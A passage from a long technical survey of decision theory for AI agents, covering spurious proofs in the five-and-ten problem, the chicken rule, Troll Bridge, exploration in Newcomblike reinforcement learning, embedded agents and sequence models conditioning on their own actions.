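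Suppose the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a working agent and −100 to a damaged one. A cosmic ray strikes the agent in one run in a million and always makes it take the right path.

| How often the agent goes right while undamaged | Chance of damage, given that it goes right | E(U given right) | E(U given left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | −100 | 5 |
| On 1% of runs | About 0.01% | About 9.99 | 5 |

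In the first row, the agent loses 5 on nearly every run even though its estimates are correct. The −100 figure applies to damaged agents, and it would no longer be accurate if the agent started going right for ordinary reasons. Forced exploration would produce such runs, but what an agent learns from them is also limited.

Uncertainty doesn't necessarily block the spurious proof either. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still apply the same argument to the cases that make up that 95%.

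### The chicken rule

A more direct remedy is to prevent the agent from proving what it will do. Under the chicken rule (in full, "playing chicken with the universe"), the agent first searches for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem follows the rule, and that P is again provable. According to P, the universe outputs 0 if the agent takes the $10. But the universe's program makes it easy to prove that the universe outputs 10 in that case. Since the output can't be both, the system can also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. When the agent finds this proof, the rule makes it take the $10, so P is false. The step from "P is provable" to "P is true" therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove P.

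The formal system can also prove what the agent does when it finds the proof. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, it could also prove that the agent does take it, a contradiction. So a consistent system proves neither P nor any other statement that rules out one of the agent's actions. Without such a proof, the agent takes the $10 by default. The agent has to search somewhat further for proofs about its own action than for proofs about payoffs, because getting from P to "the agent does not take the $10" takes a few more lines.

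A variant of the rule avoids fixing the lengths of the two searches in advance. For each action, the agent checks proofs in order of length until it finds what the action leads to. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action before then, it takes the action. If the shortest proof of the payoff has n lines, a consistent system has no proof of n lines or fewer that the agent won't take the action. A spurious proof that starts from "the agent won't do this" must therefore have more than n lines.

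An agent whose logic is consistent never has to carry out the threat. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* shows that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for one class of simple agents, which search for proofs in a simple order that they know.

The chicken rule can harm an agent that accepts outside evidence about its choice. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before selecting it, so a brain scan can reveal its choice. Suppose someone shows the agent a scan on which it is about to take the $10, and the agent accepts this as proof. It then has a proof that it won't take the $5, so the chicken rule makes it take the $5.

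The rule can also make the agent suppose that its own logic is inconsistent when it considers an action it won't take. The agent in the example takes the $10, and under its program it could take the $5 only if it had found a proof of something false. This supposition does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because the payoff for taking a bill doesn't depend on how the agent came to choose it.

### Troll Bridge

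Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a problem in which the agent's reasons do affect the outcome, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth +10, being on the bridge when it blows up −10, and staying off it 0.

In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Hardly anyone thinks PA is inconsistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

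Like Soares and Fallenstein's agent, this one searches for proofs starting with the best payoff, and it stays if it finds no proof. It would therefore take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. The order of its search has the same effect as a chicken rule, which it doesn't have separately. If it could prove that it won't cross, it could also prove that crossing leads to +10, since anything follows from a false supposition, and it would then cross.

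Let B be "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose B is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent must have found a proof that crossing leads to +10 or to 0.
4. PA therefore proves that crossing leads to two different payoffs, which means that it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. From this, PA can prove that crossing leads to +10. PA can also verify that the agent crosses when it has such a proof, so it proves that the agent does cross.
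6. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
7. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
8. So if B is provable, B is true. PA can carry out all of these steps, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

The agent can also prove that staying leads to 0. It finds nothing better, so it stays.

Demski's post applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, and a commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The proof above avoids the problem by ordering the steps differently. *Pitfalls with Proofs* retells the problem with an agent called Rob, and a commenter there objects that Rob can't assume his own logic is consistent, so the proof can't begin. That objection is fair against a version that assumes consistency, but the proof above derives an inconsistency without making that assumption.

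Another commenter pointed out that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. If the agent crosses when it finds no proof, step 3 fails. Demski responded by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Demski had not checked this variant in detail, but argued that it would be worrying anyway if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

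### The same bridge with probabilities

Demski doesn't blame the logical agent for not crossing, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that crossing is safe. An agent that weighs risks ought to do better, because it can be fairly confident that its logic is consistent and accept a small chance of disaster.

The probabilistic agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can disprove. It follows a version of the chicken rule:

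- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line. With B as before, suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses. It crossed either because crossing had the higher expectation or because P(cross) was 0. But the agent is certain of B, so if crossing has a conditional expectation, it is −10, which is below the 0 for staying. The agent therefore crossed because P(cross) was 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if B is provable, then B is true, so by Löb's theorem B is provable. The agent becomes certain that crossing leads to −10, and stays.

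The size of the loss makes no difference to this argument. Demski points out that the agent still refuses to cross if the loss from an explosion is only 0.000001. If the loss is L and the chance of crossing safely is p, an agent weighing the risk would cross whenever 10p > L(1 − p), or p > L/(10 + L).

| Cost of an explosion | Chance of safety that would justify crossing | The agent's estimate for crossing | What it does |
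|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 50% | −10 | Stays |
| 1 | Above about 9% | −1 | Stays |
| 0.000001 | Above about 1 in 10 million | −0.000001 | Stays |

In the last row, the agent gives up 10 to avoid a loss of a millionth, even if it is almost certain that its own logic is consistent. This confidence has no effect because the agent conditions on crossing and then becomes certain that the first line of its rule applied.

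Andrew Sauer objected in a comment that an agent that was confident but not certain of its consistency would cross, since crossing has an expected utility above zero. Demski replied that an uncertain agent still believes what it can prove, and later added the probabilistic version to the post. The agent only has to believe the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, not know every logical truth. A later commenter doubted that Löb's theorem applies to an agent with such limits. Demski answered that a limited theorem prover can still use the theorem to reason about itself, but conceded that this takes further assumptions, since the prover might not find the right proof.

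Löb's theorem also creates an obstacle for a logical agent that must prove its actions will meet some standard in order to keep its properties over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. In the bridge problem, however, probabilistic reasoning makes the agent's behaviour harder to excuse.

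### An agent that stops crossing

To examine whether an agent could learn that the bridge is safe by crossing it, Demski considers an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. The troll now blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses while exploring, because a coin toss is not a good reason to cross.

The proof adapts easily. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 on a particular round, and it crosses anyway. It knew that staying was better, so it must have crossed because it was exploring or following the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. The agent can prove this implication itself, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10.

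Demski also describes an agent that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Such an agent may cross for a long time, collect +10 whenever it isn't exploring, and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. One day it finds the proof and stops crossing, although the bridge hasn't changed and no bad result prompted it to stop. If it has made a thousand safe crossings by then, it has earned 10,000, and it gives up another 10 on every later round. Demski leaves out the proof for this case, which is more complicated than the others.

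An ordinary reinforcement learner, which adjusts its estimates from rewards and does no logical reasoning, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. Whether it fails depends on its initial estimate of the reward for crossing. If the estimate starts at +5, the learner will cross, get +10, and keep crossing, with occasional explosions when it explores. If the estimate starts at −5, the learner will cross only when it explores and get −10 each time, so its estimate will stay negative.

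The second learner is unlucky, but its reasoning is sound, because every crossing it has made has ended in an explosion. Demski considers a harsher troll that punishes crossing unless the agent already has a record of successful crossings, so no learner can ever succeed. Demski still finds the learner's reaction reasonable, because it makes sense to stop doing something that has gone badly every time. The logical agent, by contrast, refuses to cross whatever estimate it started with, even after a long record of successful crossings.

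### Whether refusing is a mistake

In one commenter's short, sane-sounding version of the reasoning, the agent thinks that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent concludes that the bridge would blow up and that it had better not cross.

Demski agreed that this is not obviously wrong for the logical agent, but objected to judging an action by what it would reveal about the agent's sanity. For example, a chess player might see that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She might then reject this winning move because she reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves.

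Demski eventually conceded that a player with independent evidence that she is playing badly today may reasonably expect to bungle a difficult sequence. But it is a mistake to think a move is foolish only because a fool would follow it with more foolish moves. Demski thinks the probabilistic agent on the bridge makes this mistake. It has no prior reason to think crossing is foolish, and even if it did, it would have no reason to be certain.

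A defender of the agent can reply that B is true, since anyone who knows the agent's source code and sees it start to cross should expect an explosion. One commenter accepts this but thinks B is the wrong counterfactual for the agent to use. The commenter argues that the consistency of the agent's logic affects whether it crosses, not the other way round, so the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. Another commenter argues that the agent's action does control whether PA is consistent, in the sense that its source code implies it won't cross, so PA would be inconsistent if it did. Demski doesn't find that idea absurd in itself, but does find it absurd that the bridge would certainly blow up merely because the agent thinks so. Demski also notes that agents who think this way get poor results.

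According to Demski, the crux for the logical version is whether an agent can reasonably think that it controls the consistency of its own logic. Defenders of proof-based agents say it can, and that the problem is therefore unfair.

Much of this repeats the dispute over the smoking lesion. In both problems, an internal fault would make the agent more likely to act and also cause the harm, and the agent abstains because acting would be a sign of the fault. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", and argues that proof-based agents resemble EDT agents because both add the action to what they know and look at what follows. The tickle defence helps little here, because the agent already has its full source code and so isn't missing some feeling that would make its choice uninformative. Demski has often defended EDT against similar criticisms, but says those defences work for the chess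 example and not for the bridge.

If the agent's reasoning is at fault, it is hard to say what should replace it. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. Another proposed replacement judges what would follow from an action by the lengths of proofs. It generalises the chicken rule and fails in the same way, and Eisenstat's problem was originally a counterexample to it.

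One commenter suggests letting the agent stop thinking about a topic, or return to its earlier beliefs after an unhelpful line of thought. Demski replies that the damaging proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before its estimates are any good. An agent that mistook a useful line of thought for a harmful one would also have no way to discover the mistake. Returning to earlier beliefs can also leave the agent open to punishment. Suppose a predictor rewards one action and punishes the others, but only for agents that have realised this. An agent that realises it and then forgets no longer knows which action is rewarded, but the predictor can still punish it for choosing another.

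*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), also by Demski, discusses two other ways an agent could come to cross the bridge. It could follow logic somewhat loosely, so that finding a proof doesn't make it completely certain. This can block the argument, but Demski finds it unprincipled, because bringing the agent's beliefs closer to logic would improve the beliefs but make its decisions much worse. The agent could instead use "CDT", Demski's term here for any theory that uses counterfactuals, whether causal, logical or of some other kind. Eisenstat had presented the problem as an argument for CDT in this sense, and Demski was sceptical for a long time. Such an agent keeps its estimate of what would happen if it crossed separate from what it can prove would follow from crossing. In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, a commenter objected that this means ignoring conclusive evidence. Demski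 accepted that drawback, because an agent whose expectations always respect logical implication can't cross.

### Running a modified copy of the agent

In December 2021, JoshuaOSHickman, a software engineer who posts on the Alignment Forum, proposed a different way for the agent in the five-and-ten problem to evaluate its actions. The original agent looks for proofs about what happens if its own program outputs 10. The new agent builds a second program, identical to its own except that it always outputs 10 in this situation, and looks for proofs about what happens if that program runs in the agent's place.

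In symbols, let A₅ and A₁₀ be the modified programs, and let U(X) be the universe's output when program X is in it. The agent searches for a proof that

U(A₅) = x and U(A₁₀) = y

with x greater than y. It outputs 5 if it finds one and 10 if it doesn't.

The Löbian argument no longer works. Let Q be "U(A₅) = 5 and U(A₁₀) = 0", and suppose that Q is provable. The agent then outputs 5, as before. But this doesn't make the second half of Q true, because A₁₀ outputs 10 whatever the agent does, and the universe pays 10 for it. A short calculation refutes Q, so a consistent system can't prove Q, and it can't prove that a proof of Q would make Q true. The agent finds no reason to take the $5 and takes the $10.

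The same device also stops an agent from inferring its motive from its action. A sensible professor who imagines slashing his own tyres might conclude that it must be a good idea, because he would never do it without an excellent reason. If he instead imagines someone just like himself whose tyres are now flat, he concludes only that he can't drive to work.

The proposal can also handle decisions made in stages. Suppose the agent first names a prize of $0, $5 or $10, then picks a prize, and gets paid only if the two match. When the agent considers naming $10, the modified program must make the second choice knowing that it has already named $10. The agent therefore takes a description of itself as input, so that the modified program reasons about itself rather than the original.

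One commenter agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem, but called it basically CDT, since replacing the agent's output amounts to a do() operation. It might therefore fail on the harder problems that led people to proof-based agents. JoshuaOSHickman answered that the aim was only to let agents that prove things about themselves make very simple decisions, and that the same construction could probably serve other decision theories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had published the problem, took months to respond, and by JoshuaOSHickman's account sent a single dismissive sentence.

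The more serious limitation arises when others can read the agent's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if doing so makes the other player cooperate. It then defects against a program that always cooperates, because that program would have cooperated anyway. The agent compares a modified version of its program that always cooperates, which would get 0, with one that always defects, which would get 1. It therefore defects and gets 1, although an agent that responded to the opponent in the right way could have got 2.

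A March 2022 restatement deals with this by assuming that other agents don't distinguish between a program that reaches a choice by deliberating and one with the choice written in beforehand. JoshuaOSHickman argues that cooperative agents should want to treat the two alike anyway, because an agent that defects against every unconditional cooperator discourages people from committing to cooperate. That may be a good reason to design agents this way, but an agent can't count on its opponents having the same design. The restatement concedes that the assumption is restrictive and that a powerful predictor needn't satisfy it, and presents the proposal as one possible solution.

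The same assumption would determine whether the agent crosses the bridge. In the purely logical version, the troll cares only whether PA is consistent, and modifying the program so that it always crosses doesn't change that. An agent using the proposal could no longer prove that crossing leads to −10, unless PA proves falsehoods. It couldn't prove that crossing leads to +10 either, but if it worked with probabilities, it could weigh the risk and cross. In the probabilistic version, the troll punishes agents that cross because of the chicken rule, while the modified program crosses because someone wrote the action in. If the troll lets that program pass, the agent will estimate +10 and cross. If the troll counts a written-in action as another dumb reason, it would blow up the bridge under the modified program, and the agent would again not cross.

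## What experience can and cannot correct

The agents in the five-and-ten problem go wrong by reasoning, before they have tried anything. Most agents can also learn from results, and should soon correct a bad estimate once results contradict it. But an agent's estimates determine which results it gets. The traveller who thought route A was worth 4 took route B every day, so she never found out that A was worth 7.

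### Exploration

The standard model of this problem is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different rates. Suppose lever A pays $1 on 70% of pulls and lever B on 50%. An agent that doesn't know this pulls each lever once, and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average so far. There is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that A pays nothing on its first pull and B pays $1. The agent's estimates are then $0 for A and $1 for B. B's average will fall towards $0.50, but it can never reach $0, so the agent never pulls A again. It earns 20 cents less per pull, on average, than it would by pulling A.

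Exploration corrects this. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent has some small probability ε of taking an action other than the one that looks best. If ε is 10%, the unlucky agent pulls A about one time in ten. After a few dozen of these pulls, A's average will very probably be above B's, and the agent switches. It then earns 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 68 cents per pull, 2 cents less than the best possible. It can recover most of the 2 cents by exploring less and less, as long as it never stops. Exploring with probability 1/t on pull t works in principle, because the expected number of exploratory pulls, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit.

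Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory pulls as a separate case and conclude that A pays well on them, without changing its mind about ordinary pulls. They suggest a rule, similar to the chicken rule, under which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one.

Exploration relies on the agent facing similar choices many times and surviving its mistakes. It also relies on an exploratory act having the same result as a deliberate one. The results differed on Troll Bridge because the troll punished exploration itself.

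### A theft that pays only as an exception

In Demski and Garrabrant's security guard example, the interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who would not steal. Suppose the applicant explores, as everyone else does. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly.

Suppose an honest shift is worth 10 to the guard, a theft adds 5, and the interviewer hires anyone whose program steals on at most 1% of shifts.

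| The guard's policy | Honest shift | Shift with a theft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal on 1% of shifts, at random | 10 | 15 | 10.05 |
| Steal on 99% of shifts | Not hired | Not hired | 0 |

A guard that follows the first policy learns that stealing is better by 5. This is correct for a theft that nobody could have predicted. But if the guard starts stealing regularly, the next interviewer will turn it down. The guard could not have learned this from any number of random thefts, because each one took place under a policy of hardly ever stealing.

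The rejections give the guard new evidence, but it receives them at the interview, when it isn't stealing anything. An agent that keeps a separate average for each act has no reason to connect the rejections with theft. It would need to estimate the value of a policy to make that connection.

### Learners that settle on the wrong policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study this kind of problem in general in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their leading example is a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving looks better. But once people know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it, so its journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

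In an ordinary learning problem, the reward depends on the state of the world and the action. In what Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process, the reward can also depend on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. They consider agents that learn a value for each action, mostly take the action with the highest value, and sometimes explore.

Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small prizes. The agent's policy takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p but can't foresee the random draw that selects the act. It fills the opaque box with probability p.

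| | Opaque box full (probability p) | Opaque box empty (probability 1 − p) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

Taking both boxes is better by 5 under every policy. But the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p is 1. Suppose an agent starts out taking one box and explores 10% of the time.

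| What the agent usually does | p | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the agent finds that taking both boxes yields 14 and taking one yields 9, so it switches to taking both. Switching lowers its overall average from 9.5 to 5.5 per round, even though its estimates are accurate throughout. It doesn't switch back, because taking both boxes still yields 5 more than taking one.

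Here, a policy is ratifiable if it only ever takes actions with the highest value available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-learning agent settles on a policy at all, the policy must be ratifiable. They assume that the agent's estimates become accurate once its policy settles, and that it eventually almost always takes an action that looks best. If the agent settled on a policy that regularly took an inferior action, it would learn that another action was better and change its policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the agent can never settle on the best policy, which earns 10 instead of 5.

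Exploration leads the agent away from the better policy. An agent that stopped exploring while its estimate for taking both boxes was still low would never see the 14 and would keep earning 10. An untested low estimate reduced the agent's earnings in the two-armed bandit, but here it increases them by 5 a round.

The result also depends on whether the predictor can foresee the agent's random choices. If it predicts every act with 99% accuracy, including exploratory ones, the agent will earn far more on average by taking one box and will learn to do so. Bell and colleagues treat that version as an ordinary learning problem. They consider their own version, in which the predictor knows only the probabilities of the agent's choices, more realistic for AI, because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals those probabilities. The same learning algorithm can therefore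 end up behaving like an EDT agent in the first version and like a CDT agent in the second.

An agent could instead learn a value for each policy. If it always took one box for a while and then always took both, it would find that the first policy earned 10 and the second 5. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually finds that such learners converge on the policy with the highest conditional expectation among those they consider. But there are many more policies than actions, and others may need time to notice when the agent changes policy. Bell and colleagues leave open how practical the approach is.

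Some agents never settle. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise, and Death knows the agent's probabilities. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which averages 5 and is also the only ratifiable policy. An agent that takes the best-looking action except when it explores can't settle on an even mix. If it explores 1% of the time, it puts 99% of its probability on one city, and Death usually goes there too, so the agent averages 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 10, or about 0.2. When that city starts to look bad, the agent switches to the other one, and Death follows. Over time the agent might visit each city equally often, as a coin-tosser would, but get almost none of the reward.

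Softmax agents choose better-looking actions more often without always choosing the best, so they can keep to a mixed policy. In a variant of the problem where being caught in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. In simulations, softmax agents reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions where such agents almost surely never settle, because they drift away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close to it. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 10 for losing, against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, the agents' policies cycled. Bell and colleagues conjecture that this cycling never stops.

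### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole policy

An agent that acts repeatedly can condition on its next action alone, or on everything it plans to do. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that this choice gives EDT two versions, while CDT has only one. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, a the next action, e the next observation, and π the agent's policy for later steps.

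| Theory | Probability of the next observation |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e given h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e given h, a, π) |
| Causal | P(e given h, do(a)) |

Each theory adds the utility of the next observation to the value of what follows, which it calculates by the same rule, up to the end of the agent's life.

Their example is a variation on the smoking lesion. A parasite makes people sick and also makes them want to stroke cats. Suppose half of all people have it, and 80% of people with the parasite would stroke a kitten, compared with 20% of those without it. An agent knows that it will meet a kitten tomorrow and plans not to stroke it. A policy-evidential agent conditions on this plan, so its estimate that it has the parasite drops from 50% to 20% today. An action-evidential agent's estimate stays at 50% until the kitten arrives. In Everitt and colleagues' version,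 where meeting a kitten is uncertain, the policy-evidential agent therefore declines to pay a doctor for a test and treatment, while the action-evidential agent pays.

The policy-evidential agent has reassured itself with a plan, which seems even harder to defend than abstaining from the kitten. Everitt and colleagues argue that it mostly could not also make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rained, because most such plans fail a test of consistency. The agent considers only policies that it would still want to follow when the time came, and it would rarely want to act so out of character if it did rain.

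CDT has no second version because intervening on a future action provides no evidence about the present:

P(e given h, do(π)) = P(e given h, do(a)),

where the π on the left includes the next action a. A CDT agent can still plan ahead. Suppose that before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, it can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. It signs, because the fine makes one box better by $1,000 and the predictor will foresee this. If the predictor is right, it leaves with $700,000, against $1,000 without the contract. Either kind of EDT agent expects to take one box anyway, and keeps the $300,000.

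All three theories, including CDT, treat past actions as evidence. Everitt and colleagues' CDT agent treats its next action as an intervention, but once it has acted, the action becomes part of the history h. If it stroked a kitten yesterday, it assigns a higher probability today to having the parasite.

### When one's own acts are evidence about others

Meulemans and colleagues build on the action-evidential version. To evaluate a candidate policy, their agent replaces its predictions of its own behaviour with that policy, but keeps its predictions of what it would observe after each action. It then selects the candidate with the highest expected total reward, which they call an embedded best response.

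A conventional "decoupled" agent treats its policy as separate from the world and updates its beliefs only on what it observes. An embedded agent maximises in much the same way, but it also updates on its own actions, because its hypotheses describe whole worlds that include the agent, and its action can rule some of those worlds out.

Updating on its own acts is not enough to make an agent cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent whose initial beliefs treat its policy and its environment as independent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. For an agent's acts to be evidence about other agents, it must start with some belief that they may be similar to it.

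They illustrate this with two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs from the copies' dilemma: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if they differ. Each agent cares only about the current round and doesn't know that the other is a copy. Let w be its current belief that they are copies, and c the chance that an unrelated opponent would cooperate. Then

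cooperating is worth 2w + (1 − w) × 2c

defecting is worth w + (1 − w) × (1 + 2c).

The difference is 2w − 1, so the agent cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy, whatever the value of c.

The agents start by defecting if w is below one half. Each round of matching moves then raises w, because copies always match and unrelated agents sometimes don't. If the initial belief is α, and an unrelated policy would have defected in every round so far with probability m, then

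w = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Here is an example with α = 0.2 and made-up values for m.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | w | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 56% | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate. But if 30% of the policies the agent considers possible would defect forever against a defector, m never falls below 0.3, w never rises above 45%, and the two copies defect forever. To cooperate, they would have needed an initial belief above 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. The agents do learn from experience, but whether they learn enough to cooperate depends on their starting beliefs.

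Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should start with a high belief that its world contains two copies of one program. The description of such a world is roughly half as long as that of a world with two different programs of similar size, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will take the possibility seriously. This argument gives a reason to hold the belief before any evidence comes in, but it is less persuasive to someone who doubts that description length is a guide to truth.

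A decoupled agent can also learn to cooperate with its copy by falsely believing that the environment copies its moves. It then cooperates to make the other agent cooperate. Their moves always match, so nothing it sees contradicts this belief. To distinguish it from the true one, an agent would have to change its own move while its copy's program ran unchanged.

Independent exploration does that, and it teaches the agents to defect. When one of two cooperating copies defects on a private coin toss, the other usually still cooperates, and the explorer gets 3 instead of 2. Learning to defect from this repeats the security guard's mistake. Defection also follows from Bell and colleagues' result that, against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its policy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in the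 prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect.

Without exploration, almost any behaviour can last. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any fixed policies without randomness, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy a best response and that the agent's observations never contradict. An agent might believe that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic. An embedded agent might also believe that a departure would be a sign that it lives in a bad world. In either case, the agent never departs from its routine, so it never gets the evidence that could correct its belief.

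An ideal Bayesian agent places some value on information, but often not enough to overcome a belief in catastrophe. Adding random exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, can guarantee that a decoupled agent eventually behaves optimally. This guarantee is weak because exploration might disable the agent, and once an agent can no longer affect anything, every policy is optimal. Meulemans and colleagues leave safe exploration for embedded agents as an open problem.

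### Taking one's own guess for an expert's choice

Treating one's own acts as evidence can also produce beliefs with no basis. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines this error in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as large language models do. Such a model can learn from records of an expert at work and then act by doing what it predicts the expert would do next.

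In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the records every opened box contains a prize. The model then has to choose without this information. It assigns probability 1/2 to the expert opening each box, and picks box 1 at random. If it then conditions on this choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, because the expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize were there. It would have made the same error with box 2, although the true chance of a prize is 1/2 for either box.

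The proposed repair is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and everything it observes as ordinary evidence. With θ for the location of the prize,

P(θ = 1 given A = 1) = 1, but P(θ = 1 given do(A = 1)) = 1/2.

The model then updates on the effects of its actions but not on having chosen them. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it infers that the prize is in box 2. The conditioning model can't update on the frog, because it gives zero probability to an expert opening a box with a frog in it and would have to divide zero by zero.

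The error can also persist through a lot of contrary experience. Suppose the expert chooses the better box 90% of the time, and the better box pays out on 60% of tries and the worse one on 40%. A model picks box 1 several times in a row and loses each time. Each loss multiplies the odds that box 1 is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. But if the model also counts its own choice as an expert's, each choice multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds that box 1 is better therefore increase sixfold each time the model chooses it and loses.

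| Losses in a row on box 1 | Belief that box 1 is better, conditioning on own choices | The same, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 86% | 40% |
| 2 | 97% | 31% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 23% |

The more often the conditioning model loses on box 1, the surer it becomes, and the more often it picks box 1 again.

Choosing each action by the repaired rule amounts to Thompson sampling, in which the model draws a guess about where the prize is from its current beliefs and does what the expert would do if the guess were right. Ortega and colleagues show that under broad conditions the model's behaviour converges to the expert's. They also find that supervised training can teach a system to condition on data, by using factual error signals, or to intervene, by using counterfactual ones.

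The repair requires knowing what causes what, because conditioning would be right if the action came first and determined where the prize went. The repair makes no difference when the model has all the information the expert had, because its action then provides no further evidence about the boxes.

Ortega and colleagues tell an agent to disregard its own acts as evidence, and Meulemans and colleagues tell it to use them. The advice conflicts less than it seems to. The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because someone told the expert where it was, but the model's own choice is not, because the model lacks that information. An embedded agent whose hypotheses included a correct account of itself, as choosing boxes without knowing where the prize is, would condition on its choice and still put the chance of a prize at 1/2. Meulemans and colleagues' convergence results assume that the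 agent's hypotheses include the true world with the agent in it, and a model built only from an expert's records doesn't meet that assumption. The clinic's records misled an agent in the same way, because they came from physicians who knew each patient's age. The two approaches do disagree about the copy. Its choice matches the agent's own, so the agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will do, but an agent that always intervenes on its acts ignores that evidence and defects.

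### What language models say they would do

Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues tested which decision theory language models favour in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Some questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, and others ask what to do when the theories disagree. Models from different companies varied a good deal in the theory they favoured. Those that did better on the first kind of question leaned more towards EDT, and each model's leaning was fairly consistent across questions. By contrast, in a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, more philosophers favoured taking both boxes (31%) than taking one (21%). The models are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. A model's answers also don't establish how it would act after learning by trial and error, since an agent that explores independently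 of its copies can learn to defect whatever theory it endorses in conversation.

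## Letting the agent select its own counterfactual model

In most of the cases so far, a designer chose in advance whether the agent would condition on its actions, intervene on them or follow some other rule. The agent could revise its estimates from experience, but it could not change the rule that produced them. An agent could instead compare several counterfactual models and use whichever predicts the most utility. Nisan Stiennon proposed a way to do this in a short series of online posts in 2018.

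### An environment that rewards good counterfactuals

Stiennon's *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a family of decision problems in which the agent reports what to expect from each action, and the environment carries out the action with the highest expected utility. With a small probability ε, the environment carries out a random action instead, which serves as the agent's exploration.

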